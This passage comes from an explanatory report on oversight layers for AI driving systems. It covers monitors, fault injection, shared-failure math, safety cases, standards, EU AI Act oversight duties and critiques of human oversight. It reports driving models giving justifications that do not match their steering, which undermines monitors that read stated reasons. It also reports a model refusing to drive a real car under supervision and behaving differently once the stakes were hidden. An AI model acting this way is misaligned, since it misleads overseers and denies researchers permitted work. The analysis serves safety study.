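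For the two Alpamayo models, made by Nvidia, the words had somewhat more influence but matched the direction about as often as a coin toss would. Some of the mismatch could come from the measure, because a car that nudges right around a lorry on a road that bends left still ends up to the left of where it started. The result of Manalu and colleagues' other test is harder to dismiss. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped vehicle, from the camera images. The new justifications no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match the manoeuvres those justifications described.

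These findings apply to any monitor that reads a model's stated reasons. If the stated reason for pulling out is "the cyclist is uncomfortable", the monitor may be approving an explanation that had little influence on the steering.

*Language2Drive* (2026) tested how seven driving systems respond to six improper requests, including orders to overtake immediately when that was unsafe and to follow less than a second behind another vehicle. The systems took the forbidden action in only three of the 42 tests, but their driving counted as safe in only 11. No system produced a safe fallback in the 14 tests that called for one. The systems were evidently much better at ignoring a bad order than at doing something sensible instead, though six requests are too few to rank them.

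Knowledge of local rules is another weak point. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) found that models can recognise a scene correctly and still fail to apply the traffic rule of the country they are in. That would matter behind the cyclist, because countries may differ on whether a car can cross the line to pass a slow rider. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, lists rules, norms, risk and social negotiation as the least developed areas.

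### Running the system with and without the layer

A car that tracks reasons well could still hurt more people than one that doesn't. To find out whether the layer reduces harm, engineers can run the same scenes with and without it and compare the number of harms. They also have to create failures on purpose (fault injection), because a good base controller fails too rarely for the comparison to show anything.

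In several of the tests described earlier, researchers introduced faults in the base controller, where a supervisory layer is meant to help. They blinded a simulated car to an obstacle, doubled a rover's commands and reversed a delivery robot's steering. A full test would also break the layer and whatever it depends on. Engineers could freeze the camera image, shift the lane markings by one lane, delay the monitor by half a second, put ice under the car just before the fallback starts braking, or have the remote agent give the wrong answer.

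Nobody can responsibly switch the layer off on a real road to test it. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla at low speed around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, while a person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. The other ten attempts, by Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, ended when the person braked.

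The driver braked when the car left the course as well as when it was about to hit something, and driving over a small cone in an empty car park harms nobody, so those ten interventions can't be counted as ten prevented crashes. To estimate what the braking prevented, someone would have to replay each attempt without the braking in a simulator, and the estimate would depend on the simulator.

Ramabadran and colleagues also found during development that Astra often refused to drive when the prompt or the tools made clear that the car was real. Telling it that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake only made it refuse earlier. It drove reliably once the researchers had removed most references to what was at stake. If a model behaves differently when it has signs that the situation is real, the base controller may not behave on the road as it did when engineers tested the layer in simulation.

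Testers also have to count the harms that the layer causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet drives a million hours and its base controllers create 100 hazards, each of which would end in a collision. A monitor that misses 1% of them, with a fallback that always works, leaves one collision. But suppose the monitor also brakes needlessly once every 50 hours, and one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind. That adds 20. The layer still cuts collisions from 100 to 21, which is worth having, but it causes nearly all of those that remain. A count of hazards caught would have shown a 99% success rate. (Collisions from behind may also be milder, so the comparison should include severity.)

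### When one fault disables both

The 99% figure assumes that the monitor is as likely to work when the base controller fails as at any other time. Often it is less likely to, because something the two share can make both fail.

If a monitor misses 1% of 10,000 hazards at random, it lets 100 through and cuts harm a hundredfold. But if 1,000 of those hazards come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, all 1,000 get through, along with 1% of the other 9,000. The total is then 1,090, and the monitor cuts harm only about ninefold.

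A better monitor barely helps. If *s* is the share of hazards that blind the monitor and *m* is the share it misses among the rest, the layer divides harm by 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*):

| Share of hazards that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |

If one hazard in ten comes from a fault that the monitor shares with the system it checks, the monitor can cut hazards by at most a factor of ten. Engineers would gain far more by giving the monitor its own sensor than by making its software ten times as accurate. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* forbids the monitor from using anything the base controller's obstacle detector depends on.

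Sensors are the most obvious thing a planner and its monitor can share, but not the only one. If engineers train both on the same recordings, both may fail to recognise the same unusual vehicle. If the designers never thought of the cyclist's discomfort, neither will account for it. A human monitor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A driver and a camera both see badly in fog, and a dirty lens affects both the software and a remote agent who watches the road through the car's cameras.

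Fault injection is the best way to find such links, but it reveals only the ones somebody thinks to test, so the true value of *s* is usually uncertain.

### Three million hours without a failure

Engineers could avoid this by measuring the failure rate of the complete system, including the safety layer, but that takes an enormous amount of driving when failures are rare.

If a car fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it gets through *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). At a rate of one failure in a million hours, this chance falls to 5% when *T* is about 3 million hours. So to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the car has to drive for about 3 million hours without failing. That would take one car about 342 years of driving day and night, or a thousand cars about four months. If one failure occurs, the total required rises to about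 4.7 million hours.

Strictly, the count of hours restarts whenever the software changes, and developers often change it more than once in four months. As with any such bound, the hours also have to come from conditions like those in which people will use the car.

A supervisory layer seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. Engineers could use about 30,000 hours of driving to show that the base controller creates a hazard less than once in 10,000 hours. They could then present the monitor with 299 hazards and, if it catches every one, claim that it misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying the two figures gives less than one missed hazard in a million hours, with about a hundredth of the testing needed to show that rate directly.

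The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If 10% of hazards also blind the monitor, the real rate is about eleven in a million. The 299 test hazards would not reveal this if the engineers produced them all with the sensors working. Because the shortcut avoids millions of hours of driving by assuming independence, the engineers need separate evidence for that assumption.

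### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Since no single test is enough, developers combine several in a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Part of one for the car behind the cyclist might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car will not hit a cyclist it is following | Proof of stopping distance | The brakes are weaker than the proof assumes |
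| The brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s² | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | Ice or worn tyres |
| The monitor detects cyclists in time | Test drives and injected faults | A fault that blinds car and monitor together |
| The car overtakes only for good reasons | Tests that change one reason at a time, and interviews with cyclists | A reason that nobody put on the list |

Such a table is useful mostly for its last column, which turns each assumption behind a proof into a claim that someone has to support. A critic can then challenge a particular row instead of arguing about whether the car is "safe".

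The rows have to fit together, which is difficult when one is a proof, another a percentage and another a set of interviews. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each component a contract that lists the conditions under which it works, such as lighting and sensor quality, and the requirements its output should then meet. When the conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess. A cyclist detector in heavy rain would then report "unknown" to the monitor, which could slow the car. They also argue that a strong benchmark result for one model doesn't establish that the whole system is safe, and they list combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem.

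UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, guides this work for vehicles. It covers products that operate without human supervision and requires a safety case. The standard lists the topics that the safety case must address but sets no pass mark, such as a number of miles. It also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that show after launch whether the assumptions still hold. A manufacturer could, for example, track how often the monitor fires per thousand hours and investigate if the rate differs from the one in its safety case.

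ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, either because the design is inadequate for some situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Under the standard, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then redesign the system to address the known hazards and test widely to find unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Waymo cars that drove into closed motorway lanes fit this description, since the recall attributed the problem to how the software assessed the scene, not to a broken part.

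Both standards are mainly about the risk of harm. A car that follows the cyclist lawfully and at a safe distance for ten minutes could satisfy them, so the last row of the table would have to come from the developers' own ambition or from a regulator.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

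- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

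High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and many police uses, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

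Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's rules on vehicle approval. The Act only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules. But the Act does list safety components in the management of road traffic as high-risk, so an AI system that helps a traffic centre decide whether a car may cross the double line could fall under Article 14.

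The list of abilities resembles the conditions under which a driver can step in. It requires that people be able to notice and intervene, but an important gap is that it sets no measure of how often they succeed. Some drivers on the Swedish test track hit the obstacle even though they knew the car's limits and had a working brake pedal.

### Does an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably tell the two apart.

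His second, more serious objection is that a rule requiring oversight may make a flawed system look acceptable even if the oversight doesn't work. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor. On this view the rule is worse than no rule, because without it the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself or give it up.

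The evidence on human supervision, including the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, supports much of the first objection. The second is harder to test because nobody can observe what agencies would have done without such rules. The "Level 2 loophole" that Koopman describes is at least an example of the same pattern, in which a company escapes stricter rules by naming a human supervisor.

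Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Others have tried to defend human oversight by setting out the conditions it needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A tired remote agent with a blurred image fails at least one of these conditions, even if that agent is officially the overseer. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes building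 distrust of them into institutions, for example through collective decisions and limited terms.

A defender of the AI Act could also reply that human oversight under Article 14 is not supposed to excuse a bad system, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and robustness and requires providers to manage risks. This is a fair but incomplete answer to the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems, because providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

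Part of Green's demand is easy to meet. An operator can plant known errors among the cases its supervisors see and count how many they catch, as airports do when they insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays their screeners check. If supervisors catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the safety case can report that rate instead of only saying that there is oversight. Supervisors may learn to recognise planted cases, so these have to look like real ones. A high catch rate would not meet the other part of Green's demand, because it has no bearing on whether the agency should be using the algorithm at all.
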